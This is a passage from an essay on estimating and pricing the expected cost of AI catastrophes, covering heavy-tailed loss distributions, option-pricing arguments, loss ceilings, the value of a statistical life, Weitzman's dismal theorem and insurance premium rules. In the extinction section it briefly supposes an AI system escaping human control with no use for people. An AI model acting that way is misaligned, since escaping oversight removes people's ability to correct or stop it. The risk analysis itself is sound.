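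An option can have a finite price even when the mean of the asset's future price is infinite. Suppose an asset will be worth $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite. Suppose the asset is equally useful in every case, and its price doubles from one case to the next only because the dollar is worth half as much. Weighting each probability by the value of a dollar, then rescaling so that they sum to 1, gives 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on. The mean under these probabilities is $3, which is the forward price. A call with a strike of $2 costs $1, and put-call parity holds.

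In the full model, the heavy upper tail of the log price, x, comes from states in which the dollar has lost nearly all its value. The weighting multiplies that tail by e^(−x), which exactly offsets the growth of e^x in the expected price and leaves a power of x with a finite integral. The risk-neutral measure is therefore not log-stable, even though the real-world distribution is. The mean price under the risk-neutral measure is only just finite, and McCulloch notes that the average of any power of the price above the first is infinite. So the price has a finite mean and an infinite variance under this measure, which is at the very edge of what Taleb's proof allows.

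McCulloch answers Samuelson and Merton by showing that option prices can be finite under these distributions, but he does not show that they must be. He gets finite averages for U_A and U_N by assuming that the logarithm of each has β = −1. McCulloch and Lee (2008), in *Estimation of Risk Neutral Measures using the Generalized Two-Factor Log-Stable Option Pricing*, say they had "no choice" about this if they wanted to price options at all.

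McCulloch and Lee tested the models on 100 sets of S&P 500 option prices from 2006. McCulloch's 2003 version fitted exactly as well as Carr and Wu's, with α at 1.74, because the best fit set the extra component to zero. A more flexible version, in which U_A and U_N can move together, fitted best, reducing the average pricing error from 3.48 to 0.013 on their measure. On average, its parameters imply a real-world β of −0.956. Since this is slightly above −1, the real-world log return keeps a power law in its upper tail, and the expected level of the index is infinite even though the model's option prices are finite. They estimated β from option prices alone, so the result depends heavily on their assumptions about U_A and U_N.

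### From share prices to losses

An expected catastrophe cost is a real-world mean, so a finite price for a forward on losses from AI catastrophes, if people traded one, would not show that the expected loss was finite. The $3 forward price was also finite, although the real-world mean was infinite.

For losses, the weighting may also work in the opposite direction. McCulloch's extreme prices occur when a dollar is worth little, whereas a huge catastrophe makes people poorer, so a dollar is worth more to them. To reverse the coin-tossing example, suppose losses of $2, $4, $8 and so on have real-world probabilities of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, and the value of a dollar doubles at each step. The expected loss is then $3, but the price of full cover is infinite.

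Carr and Wu's solution doesn't apply to AI catastrophes either. A share's heavy tail can be on the downside because the owner can lose no more than the price of the share, but the harm an AI system does to other people has no such limit. When that harm is measured as a loss, its heavy tail is the upper one, which setting β to −1 would remove. An analyst who did that would get a finite mean by assuming that extreme catastrophes are far rarer than a power law implies.

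The older objection matters for anyone who estimates losses by their order of magnitude. Suppose an analyst puts the median cost of a catastrophe at $100 billion and allows for error in the logarithm of that figure. The expected cost is finite if the error is normally distributed, but infinite if it follows Student's t, a common heavy-tailed substitute, with any finite number of degrees of freedom. The analyst could then get a finite answer only by setting a maximum loss, and the answer would depend on the maximum chosen.

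## The case that losses have a ceiling, so the tail cannot run away

A catastrophe cannot destroy more wealth than exists or kill more people than are alive. If a loss X can never exceed some ceiling H, then X² can never exceed H², and the same holds for every higher power, so the mean, the variance and all higher moments are finite. On this view, an infinite variance can only be a property of the curve fitted to the losses.

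Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that a war can't kill more people than the world's population, and a firm can't lose more than its capitalization. They therefore argue that if the data on such a quantity suggest a tail index below 1, the infinite mean is only apparent.

The right ceiling depends on whose losses we are counting. An AI developer's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, while the harm to everyone else can be far larger. Taleb and Cirillo mention a similar problem with capped reinsurance contracts. A reinsurer can sell many of them on the same source of risk, and each contract raises the reinsurer's maximum loss.

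### What the ceiling leaves unchanged

Chen and Wang accept that the financial world is finite. They use infinite-mean models anyway because these often fit the data better, and they warn that putting bounds on them "may give varying or even misleading results".

Suppose catastrophes start at $10 billion, as in the running example, with α = 0.8 and a ceiling of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. Only about one catastrophe in 1,600 would reach the ceiling. With a ceiling of $80 quadrillion (8 billion lives at $10 million each), about one in 330,000 would. An observer of a hundred catastrophes would probably have seen none reach the ceiling, and the average of the observed losses would still jump around as it does when the mean is infinite. Taleb and Cirillo agree that the bounded and unbounded tails are nearly impossible to tell apart until losses come close to H.

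A ceiling on losses makes the variance finite, but its value mostly reflects where we put the ceiling. At α = 1.5, the standard deviation is about $197 billion with a ceiling of $100 trillion, and about $1.06 trillion with a ceiling of $80 quadrillion. Adding a ceiling therefore does little to help anyone who needs the variance.

Insurers may also refuse to pool extremely heavy-tailed losses even when those losses are bounded, according to work by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden that Chen and Wang cite.

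### The mean under a ceiling

The mean is what matters for expected cost, and we can calculate it exactly. Suppose that any catastrophe that would have cost more than H costs H instead. Insurers call the result a limited loss. As *Extreme-case Range Value-at-Risk under Increasing Failure Rate* (2025) notes, its mean is the full mean minus the expected excess above H, provided the full mean is finite. To cover the case where it isn't, we can add up thin layers, as for the excess above K. Every catastrophe costs at least θ, and a slice at any higher loss x pays out with probability (θ/x)^α, so

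capped mean = θ + ∫ (θ/x)^α dx, from θ to H

= θ + θ[1 − (θ/H)^(α−1)]/(α−1)

= θ[α − (θ/H)^(α−1)]/(α−1).

The ceiling appears only in the term (θ/H)^(α−1). As H rises, this term vanishes if α is above 1, which leaves the familiar θα/(α−1), and grows without limit if α is below 1. (At α = 1 the formula becomes θ[1 + ln(H/θ)].)

| Tail index α | Mean severity, ceiling of $100 trillion | Mean severity, ceiling of $80 quadrillion | Mean severity, no ceiling |
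|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $29.8 billion | $30.0 billion | $30 billion |
| 1.1 | $70 billion | $90 billion | $110 billion |
| 1.01 | $98 billion | $157 billion | $1,010 billion |
| 0.8 | $275 billion | $1,160 billion | infinite |

One ceiling is 800 times as high as the other. At α = 1.5, this makes almost no difference to the mean, as with the cutoffs on a share price, because the mean is finite even without a ceiling and very little of it comes from losses above $100 trillion. At α = 0.8, the higher ceiling quadruples the mean. We therefore hardly need the ceiling argument when the mean is already finite. When the mean would otherwise be infinite, a ceiling makes it finite, but we have to know how high the ceiling is to calculate the mean.

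The ceiling can still matter when the mean is finite, though. At α = 1.01, the mean without a ceiling is $1,010 billion, but about 85% of that comes from the part of losses above $80 quadrillion. Losses that large exceed the assigned value of all human lives combined, so they can't happen if the ceiling is right.

The ceiling narrows the range of expected costs. With a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and the $80 quadrillion ceiling, the expected annual cost is $300 million at α = 1.5 and $11.6 billion at α = 0.8, where it was infinite without a ceiling. These figures still differ by a factor of nearly 40, and published tail indices for other catastrophes fall on both sides of 1. The ceiling also makes it no easier to judge whether the $500 million safety programme from the running example is worth buying. Without a ceiling, the programme was worth buying if α was below 1.25, and with either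 ceiling that threshold is still between 1.2 and 1.25.

Taleb and Cirillo describe several ways to impose a ceiling, H. An analyst can discard everything above H and scale up the remaining probabilities, or pile the excess probability up at H, as in the table. They prefer a smoother method, which stretches the scale of losses so that the ceiling moves to infinity, fits a power law to the stretched losses, and converts the result back. With a $100 trillion ceiling, a $1 trillion loss hardly moves on the stretched scale, but a $90 trillion loss becomes about $230 trillion. At α = 0.8, discarding the excess gives a mean of $212 billion, stretching gives $250 billion, and piling up gives $275 billion. All of these methods require H as an input, and the choice of H matters much more than the choice of method.

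### Extinction as a lump of probability

All of this assumes that the worst catastrophes lie on the same curve as the smaller ones, which is a strange assumption for human extinction. At α = 1.1, the curve puts about one catastrophe in 39 million at the $80 quadrillion ceiling. With a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, that means one extinction in about 4 billion years. People who worry about extinction from AI usually have in mind a particular event, such as an AI system that escapes human control and has no use for people, rather than an extrapolation from $10 billion accidents. The probability of such an event could be high or low whatever the tail index of ordinary accidents.

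It is simpler to treat extinction as a lump of probability sitting at the ceiling. The expected cost is still the frequency times the mean severity and, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the mean severity is simply the loss itself when that loss is a fixed amount. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 a year. Then

expected cost = 1/10,000 × $80 quadrillion = $8 trillion a year.

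This is about 700 times the largest annual figure for the capped tail, and about 27,000 times the figure at α = 1.5. The lump would cost less than the tail at α = 1.1 only if the yearly chance of extinction were below about 1 in 90 million.

For a power law to give the same probability, α would have to fall to about 0.29. One catastrophe in ten would then cost more than $28 trillion, so the curve would match the probability of extinction but fit other losses badly.

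The annual chance of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, equivalent to about 0.75% over 75 years. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) collect estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. These run from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the danger. A group of experienced forecasters put the chance at 0.38%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a survey question about this risk. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. I don't put much weight on the agreement, since the models learned from much of the same text.

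In the running example, the tail index mattered far more than the frequency. But extinction has no tail index to get wrong. Its expected cost is proportional to its probability, and informed people's estimates of that probability differ by a factor of more than 9,000.

### What the death of everyone is worth

The $10 million per life comes from the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that agencies base this value on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death by a small amount, often around 1 in 10,000. Agencies either ask people directly or look at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together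 they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley apply this to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and judge that the package would cut the chance of one by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, which is more than the package's expected cost. Under the assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

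Shulman and Thornley count only American deaths and use the lowest official value of a life, so their estimate is a lower bound on the benefit. As with the $100 million programme in the running example, a lower bound is enough to justify buying. The weak point is the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They support it with a thought experiment but no measurement, and the conservative version of the calculation fails if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points. The package is also mostly about pandemics, with up to $10 billion of the total for AI safety and governance.

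*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers AI alone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much of this to spend depends on how much spending reduces the risk. Jones's main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation puts no value on future generations.

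Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. So fixing the value of the loss doesn't settle whether to spend anything. The average is a good argument against doing nothing, given how little the world spends now, but it depends on the ranges Jones chose.

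Growiec and Prettner model a planner deciding whether to accept AI that would raise economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but carry a one-off chance of immediate extinction. In their preferred case, the planner accepts only if that chance is below 0.28%. This threshold depends mostly on risk aversion, which in their model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a coefficient of 1 instead of their preferred 1.5, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction, and with 2, only about 0.001%. When the coefficient is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so no amount of growth makes up for a sizeable chance of losing everything. At 1 there is no such limit, but if AI were coming anyway, the planner would still permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

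### Whether small risks are a guide to extinction

One objection to the $80 quadrillion figure is that nobody could pay it, because it is far more than everyone on Earth owns combined. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from the modest sums people trade against small risks. People who don't have $10 million could not pay that much to escape certain death.

I think this objection is stronger against the ceiling than against the $8 trillion a year. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction exposes each person to a risk of the size that the agencies study, and $8 trillion is $1,000 per person. Jones's 1% risk is a hundred times larger, and people would pay less than a hundred times as much to avoid it, because each dollar they give up hurts more than the one before. Jones's full model allows for this, which is partly why it gives 15.8% of GDP while a cruder approximation in the same paper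 gives 40%.

However, the $1,000 figure is American. Lashkari's slides on Jones's paper, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, cite estimates that a 10% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 5% to 10%. Most people are much poorer than Americans, so using their willingness to pay would give a lower total. If the world average were $2 million per life, for illustration, the ceiling would be $16 quadrillion and the expected cost $1.6 trillion a year. Whether a poorer person's life should count for less in this sum is an ethical question that we can't answer with surveys of willingness to pay.

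Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner show that it is the same for a purely selfish person, who dies either way, but not for people who care about their descendants. When individuals die at different times, others are born to replace them and the family or species continues, but nothing makes up for everyone dying at once. If so, adding up 8 billion individual values leaves out part of the loss. The surveys that Shulman and Thornley cite suggest that the public is split on this and that opinions change easily. Only 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but this rose to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers asked them to suppose that life in the future would be much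 better than today.

An AI catastrophe might also leave people alive but permanently worse off. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment and the concentration of political power. A value per death does not cover either of these, and it does not account for a dollar becoming worth more to people who have lost nearly everything.

Counting future generations makes the largest difference to the ceiling. Jones adds a single future generation the size of the present one, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. This triples the value extinction would destroy and raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Some philosophers would count trillions of future people. If that made the ceiling a thousand times higher, the mean of the power law at α = 1.5 would still be $30 billion, but the expected cost of a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would rise from $8 trillion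 a year to $8 quadrillion.

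## The case that bounded losses can still carry unbounded welfare cost

A ceiling on the monetary cost of a catastrophe doesn't limit how much the loss matters to the people who live through it, because a dollar is worth more to someone who has lost nearly everything. Economists allow for this with a utility function, which assigns a level of welfare to each level of consumption, and they compare risks by average utility instead of average money. Under the most common utility function, a loss that can never exceed 100% of consumption can still reduce expected welfare by an infinite amount. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument famous in the debate over climate change.

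### A loss below 100% with an infinite welfare cost

The usual function has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that rich and poor people would give up the same percentage of their consumption to avoid the same percentage risk. For consumption c,

U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η),

where η is the coefficient of risk aversion. The value of an extra dollar, called marginal utility, is c^(−η). If consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable at η = 2 and eight times as valuable at η = 3. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, puts the range that economists normally use at 1.5 to 4. When η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

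A simplified example in Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows the consequence. Suppose a catastrophe reduces consumption from c to c/X, where X has a Pareto distribution starting at 1. If X is 10, people lose 90% of their consumption. The money loss is always below c, so all its moments are finite for any tail index α. The utility of what survives is

U(c/X) = −c^(1−η) X^(η−1)/(η−1),

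so expected utility depends on the average of X^(η−1), and

E[X^(η−1)] = α/(α − η + 1) if α is above η − 1, and infinite otherwise.

At η = 2 this is the average of X, which is finite if X has a finite mean. At η = 3 it is the average of X², which is finite only if X has a finite variance. With α = 1.5, each tenfold fall in surviving consumption is 32 times less likely than the one before. At η = 2 each fall is also 10 times worse, so successive contributions to expected utility shrink. At η = 3 each is 100 times worse, so the contributions grow.

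In the table, the chance of catastrophe is 1%, as in the running example. The last two columns show how much of their consumption people would give up for certain to remove the risk.

| Tail index α of X | Expected money loss | Sure sacrifice at η = 2 | Sure sacrifice at η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.29% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.40% | 2.0% | everything |
| 1.1 | 0.48% | 9.1% | everything |
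| 1.01 | 0.50% | 50% | everything |
| 0.8 | 0.56% | everything | everything |

The expected money loss hardly changes down the table. An entry of "Everything" means that people would accept any positive level of consumption in exchange for safety. Reducing the chance of catastrophe from 1% to one in a billion would not change those entries, because the expected welfare loss would still be infinite.

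The condition is stricter for the value of having one more dollar after the catastrophe, which depends on the average of X^η. That average is finite only if α is above η. So even at η = 2, X must have a finite variance, not just a finite mean.

### The dismal theorem

Nordhaus's example assumes a power law. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derives one from the limits of what people can learn from data, and calls the result the dismal theorem.

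The model has two dates. Consumption is 1 today and C at a date about two centuries away. Weitzman asks how much people would give up today to have one more unit of consumption, for certain, at the later date. Write Y for ln C, the growth in consumption after subtracting the damage from climate change, and β for the weight people put on the future. The answer is

E[M] = β E[C^(−η)] = β E[e^(−ηY)].

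If Y is normally distributed with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, this equals β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.

Now suppose that nobody knows s. People have n past observations of Y, which Weitzman loosely compares to the findings of n scientific studies. They also need a prior, the probabilities they assign to s before seeing the data. Weitzman uses a prior density proportional to s^(−k), because a prior that doesn't depend on the units of measurement must have this form. After people combine the prior with the data, large values of s are improbable, but their probability density falls only as a power of s, s^(−(n+k)).

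To predict Y, people average the bell curves over all the values that s might take. Far out in the tail, almost all the probability comes from the chance that s is much larger than the data suggest. The prediction, here a Student's t distribution, therefore has a power-law tail too, with a tail index of n + k − 1. As Y falls, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, faster than the tail probability shrinks, so E[M] is infinite however many observations people have. The theorem also covers shocks that don't follow a bell curve, including those with a maximum size for any given s.

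This is Samuelson's objection to heavy-tailed log returns, applied to the lower tail. A heavy lower tail caused no problem in Carr and Wu's option model, but it does here because the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

More data help in the sense that the infinite part of E[M] then comes from more extreme outcomes. If n + k is 21 and η is 2, it comes from outcomes in which consumption is below roughly 1/36,000 of today's level, which is about $1.40 a year for someone who now lives on $50,000. Nobody could survive on that, so the result depends on how the model treats consumption levels at which people would already be dead.

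### A floor based on the value of a life

Weitzman deals with this by adding a consumption floor, D, below which a person dies, and giving every outcome below D the same utility as death. He derives D from the value of a statistical life. If λ is that value divided by annual consumption, then at η = 2 the floor is D = 1/(1 + λ). He uses a rough λ of 100, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. For a threat to everyone, he thinks λ should represent something like the value of civilization, which may be much larger. A λ of 1,000 would put the floor at about 0.1%.

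With a floor, E[M] is finite. In the formal version of the theorem, E[M] grows without limit as λ rises for any fixed amount of data. If λ is fixed, enough data will bring E[M] as close as we like to its true value. The size of E[M] therefore depends on how much people know compared with how much they stand to lose.

We can add the same floor to the example with a 1% chance of catastrophe and α = 1.5. At η = 2, people would give up 1.8% of their consumption if λ is 100, and 1.9% if it is 1,000 or 10,000. At η = 3, they would give up 5%, 10% and 17% for the same three values of λ. Like the ceiling on money losses, the floor on consumption has a large effect only when the expectation would otherwise be infinite.

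The value of λ matters even without a tail. Weitzman gives the example of a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With η = 2 and λ = 1,000, people would pay about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100.

### Nordhaus and Pindyck

Nordhaus accepts the mathematics but thinks the theorem holds only under very special assumptions. If utility falls to minus infinity at zero consumption, the world should be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a 1 in 10^20 chance of collision, but no society behaves this way. He also doubts that scientists form their beliefs as the model describes, since most of what they know about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide comes from physics, not from a sample of past outcomes interpreted without prior knowledge.

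He then estimates how heavy the tail has been from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate of the Pareto parameter is 4.22 for falls of more than about 15%, and 2.36 for falls of more than 70%, with a standard error of 0.75. Taking 3 as a representative value, he concludes that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considers higher than people's actual risk aversion.

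This evidence is less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. His condition uses the exponent of the probability density, but he estimates the tail index, which is one larger. With a tail index of 3, expected marginal utility is infinite when η is 3 or more. With a tail index of 2.36, the threshold falls to 2.36, which is well inside Pindyck's range. (Nordhaus's threshold of 4 is correct for expected utility itself.) The most extreme observations also all come from Liberia, and a country in crisis can get food and aid from abroad, which would not be available after a global catastrophe.

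Pindyck objects that marginal utility can't be infinite, because zero consumption usually means death and people put a very large but finite value on avoiding it. In his model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T), so 1 + T plays the role of X. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution for T with a Pareto distribution that has a tail index of 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5 degrees of warming. He assumes that marginal utility stops rising once the loss of consumption reaches some level. The table shows the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, relative to its value today, calculated from his formulas at η = 2.

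| Loss of consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Exponential tail | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10 | 8 |
| 91% | 13 | 13 |
| 99% | 13 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 298 |
| never | 13 | infinite |

In the top row, the thin tail justifies more spending than the heavy one because it makes moderately severe warming more likely. Pindyck concludes that the distinction between fat and thin tails gives little guidance by itself. He adds that a catastrophe can be worth preventing without a fat tail if it is bad enough and not too improbable. There may be several such catastrophes, and if people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid any one of twelve, they can't pay that much for each, because the total would be 120% of GDP.

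### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman answered both critics in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, and called infinity "a side show". He was concerned that the finite answer depends on details nobody can check, such as where the floor lies. The lower rows of Pindyck's model support this, since moving the floor from a 99% loss to a 99.9% loss makes the answer almost five times larger, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would favour one over the other.

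Weitzman illustrates the difficulty with a rough calculation. Americans earn about $50,000 a year and have a value of statistical life of about $10 million, or 200 years' income. If there is a 1 in 20 chance of warming that amounts to the death of humanity, each person should be willing to pay ten years' income to avoid it. He calls the calculation easy to criticize. The centuries before the harm occurs should lower the figure, and the fact that everyone dies should raise it, perhaps by a lot.

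He also argues that a policymaker who thinks a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed model are equally likely to be right should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because ignoring a real fat tail is the worse mistake. That follows if the fat-tailed model gives the higher expected cost, which it does not in the top row of Pindyck's table.

### Which objections survive

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the criticisms into those about policy, the fat tail and the utility function. He finds that the theorem can be extended to meet the first two kinds, but that the objection to the utility function stands.

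The policy objection is that E[M] measures the value of only a tiny transfer to the future. If it is infinite, people should transfer more than a tiny amount, but they needn't transfer everything. If they could bury a store of food that was certain to survive, consumption could never fall below the size of the store, and the expected value of adding to it would be finite. Millner replies that a severe catastrophe might destroy the store as well, so he models a policy that makes the tail thinner instead. His condition for finite welfare, translated into the surviving-consumption example, is again that α exceeds η − 1. A policy that makes catastrophes less frequent but leaves α below that level would leave expected utility at minus infinity.

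Millner agrees with the critics that Weitzman's prior is open to question. The principle of maximum entropy, another standard rule for choosing a prior, gives an exponential prior for s, which Millner takes to remove the fat tail. But if the shocks are normally distributed, E[M] is still infinite after averaging over s, because for a known s it contains the factor exp(η²s²/2), which grows faster than an exponential prior shrinks. A maximum possible value for s would make it finite. However, Millner points out that even without a fat tail, any positive probability of zero consumption makes expected utility minus infinity when η is 1 or more.

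Millner suggests a utility function that removes the infinity in all these cases. Its marginal utility depends on ν + c/η instead of c, where ν is a positive constant, so both utility and marginal utility are finite at zero consumption. In a calculation with η = 4 and an extremely heavy-tailed distribution, E[M] changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but changes little once ν is above 1. Millner considers this function a reasonable way to remove the infinity without replacing it with an arbitrarily large number.

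The values of ν that give stable answers are hard to accept, though. With η = 4, ν = 1 and today's consumption set to 1, the welfare loss from losing all consumption equals only 1.6 years of consumption, valued at today's marginal utility. If zero consumption means death, this is the implied value of a life, far below the figure of about 100 years of consumption that Weitzman takes from studies of people's choices. Matching that figure requires ν of about 0.05, where E[M] is still very sensitive to ν. So Millner is right that a finite utility function removes the infinity, but a realistic value for death brings back much of the sensitivity that worried Weitzman.

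Millner also shows that finite utility for each person doesn't guarantee finite utility for society. Suppose people differ in how risk-averse they are, with ever fewer people at higher levels. If the harm to each person grows with risk aversion faster than the number of people shrinks, total welfare can be minus infinity even when consumption is positive. This result depends on adding up utilities across people whose attitudes to risk differ enormously, a step many economists would reject.

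Another problem is that Weitzman's model leaves out population. As consumption approaches zero, people die, so fewer are left to experience the misery that drives the result. Millner considers a rule that subtracts a fixed level from each living person's utility and adds up the results. Under this rule, welfare is finite if population falls fast enough as consumption shrinks, and he thinks it very likely does. Setting the fixed level requires a judgement about how good a life must be before adding it makes the world better, and that choice affects how bad extinction is.

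### What this implies for AI

Both sides of the debate mention AI, but only in passing. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other threats that might be comparable to climate change, and Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" among exotic tail events. Neither estimates a tail for these events. Weitzman says the theorem's relevance depends on the threat. He worries less about asteroids, because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and past collisions, and less about genetically modified crops, because natural selection gives some reason to expect that they won't displace wild plants. He doesn't say how runaway computers compare.

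Little or no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply the dismal theorem directly to AI. The closest is Growiec and Prettner's model, in which extinction has a finite cost and only the gains from growth can be unbounded.

Millner's point about zero consumption bears most directly on extinction. If extinction counts as zero consumption, the standard utility function gives an infinite expected cost for any positive chance of it, whether α is 1.1 or 10. To get a finite figure, an analyst has to put a finite value on everyone's death, as the $80 quadrillion ceiling does.

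## Whether the pricing argument survives without a market in AI losses

Taleb's proof relies on a market for a forward price, option prices at a range of strikes, and put-call parity to connect them. Nobody trades AI catastrophe losses, so applying the proof to those losses requires a substitute for each.

### The forward, the strikes and parity

The forward is the hardest to replace. In *Risk Neutral Option Pricing With Neither Dynamic Hedging nor Complete Markets* (2014), a preprint of the proof, Taleb explains that the forward need not trade if a dealer could reproduce it by buying and holding the asset. But nobody can buy next year's AI losses today and hold them.

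Two firms could still sign a contract in which one pays a fixed sum and the other pays whatever AI catastrophes cost next year. Suppose one dealer quoted $300 million for this contract and another quoted $1.1 billion, which are the expected annual costs in the running example at α = 1.5 and α = 1.1. A third firm could buy from the first, sell to the second and keep the difference, so the two quotes would converge. The price they converged on would depend on the dealers' beliefs and appetite for risk, because no underlying asset would determine it. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the seller, so the contract would cover losses only up to the seller's wealth.

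Betting against the shares of AI developers would be a poor hedge, because the bet can't gain more than the shares were worth and share prices often fall for reasons unrelated to a catastrophe.

Insurance layers could stand in for strikes, but few quotes are available. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from ordinary cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI or charge for it. They think explicit cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030. But they doubt that catastrophe bonds could reveal a market price for the extreme risks, because outsiders know much less than the AI companies do and issuing a bond would still require a costly risk assessment.

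If insurers quoted a price for a layer between $1 billion and $2 billion, an analyst could extrapolate from it much as Taleb and colleagues do from their anchor option. Under a power law that holds from $1 billion upwards, a layer between $100 billion and $200 billion costs 100^(1−α) times as much, which is 0.1 times at α = 1.5, 0.63 times at α = 1.1 and 2.5 times at α = 0.8. Because each layer has a limit, this method works even when the mean is infinite, but the result varies 25-fold across these values of α. With a second quoted layer, the analyst could infer the α that insurers were using, but not whether it was correct.

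Without a market in AI losses, put-call parity can only be used to check whether an analyst's estimates are consistent with one another. In a share market, the forward price supplies the mean that links calls and puts. For AI losses, the analyst has to estimate that mean as well as the expected payoffs of the call and the put.

The calculation still works without a market. Anyone with a loss distribution can average a payoff over it, even if the variance is infinite, as long as the mean is finite. But a market also supplies the mean and provides assurance that it is finite, and AI losses have no such market. The finite mean that Taleb requires is therefore an assumption that needs separate evidence for AI losses.

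Tsanakas and Desli (2005), in *Measurement and Pricing of Risk in Insurance Markets*, explain that when people can't trade every risk, many sets of prices rule out riskless profits, so each risk has a range of possible prices. If nothing were traded, the price of a $100 billion layer could be anywhere between zero and $100 billion. Economists can narrow these ranges by also excluding prices that would allow trades almost anyone would accept, but this requires assumptions about people's attitudes to risk.

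### An insurance version of the proof

Venter's *Premium Calculation Implications of Reinsurance Without Arbitrage* gives a result for insurance that closely resembles Taleb's. It considers a contract that pays a small fixed amount if losses reach some level m. Any layer is a stack of such contracts. If a layer's price always equals the total price of its contracts, then each contract's price divided by the amount it pays acts as the probability that losses reach m, and every layer costs its expected payment under the resulting distribution. This is the call-spread argument with losses in place of share prices.

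Venter uses the result to rule out common premium rules. Suppose insurers add a loading proportional to the standard deviation. The combined losses of a hundred independent truck drivers have only ten times the standard deviation of one driver's losses, so a group policy would carry a tenth of the loading per driver. A reinsurer could take on the drivers one at a time, pass them on as a group, and keep up to 90% of the loading. If the loading is proportional to the variance instead, a couple with two mobile homes in the same trailer park would pay more for one policy on both homes than for two separate policies, so they would buy two.

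Albrecht (1992) replied that it is unreasonable to demand that insurance markets be free of arbitrage, as financial markets are supposed to be. This objection is strong for AI catastrophes, because Venter's trades need insurers who will quote a price for every slice of the risk, and hardly any do.

One of Venter's examples also shows that a finite mean does not guarantee a finite price. Reinsurers often refuse to sell cover below a minimum premium per dollar of limit, however remote the layer. Venter imitates this by pricing losses that have a tail index of 2 with a distribution whose tail index is 0.1. For $1 million of cover above $1 million, the expected payment per claim is 50 cents and the charge is 60 cents. For $1 million of cover above $51 million, the expected payment is about 1,300 times smaller, but the charge is still 42 cents. Every layer has a finite price, but the charges fall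 so slowly that cover without an upper limit would cost an infinite amount. This is the reverse of McCulloch's option model, which had a finite price and an infinite real-world mean.

### Premium rules when the variance is infinite

An option trader can infer a distribution from market prices, but an actuary without market quotes has to calculate the premium from a distribution, so any error in the tail makes the premium wrong. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2022) found that the premium for cyber cover could range from affordable to prohibitive depending on the method used to estimate the tail index.

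Tsanakas and Desli distinguish the actuarial premium, which a premium rule produces, from the underwriting premium, which the customer pays. The actuarial premium is a benchmark for the underwriting premium. The table shows when common rules give a finite actuarial premium for unlimited cover on a loss X with a power-law tail.

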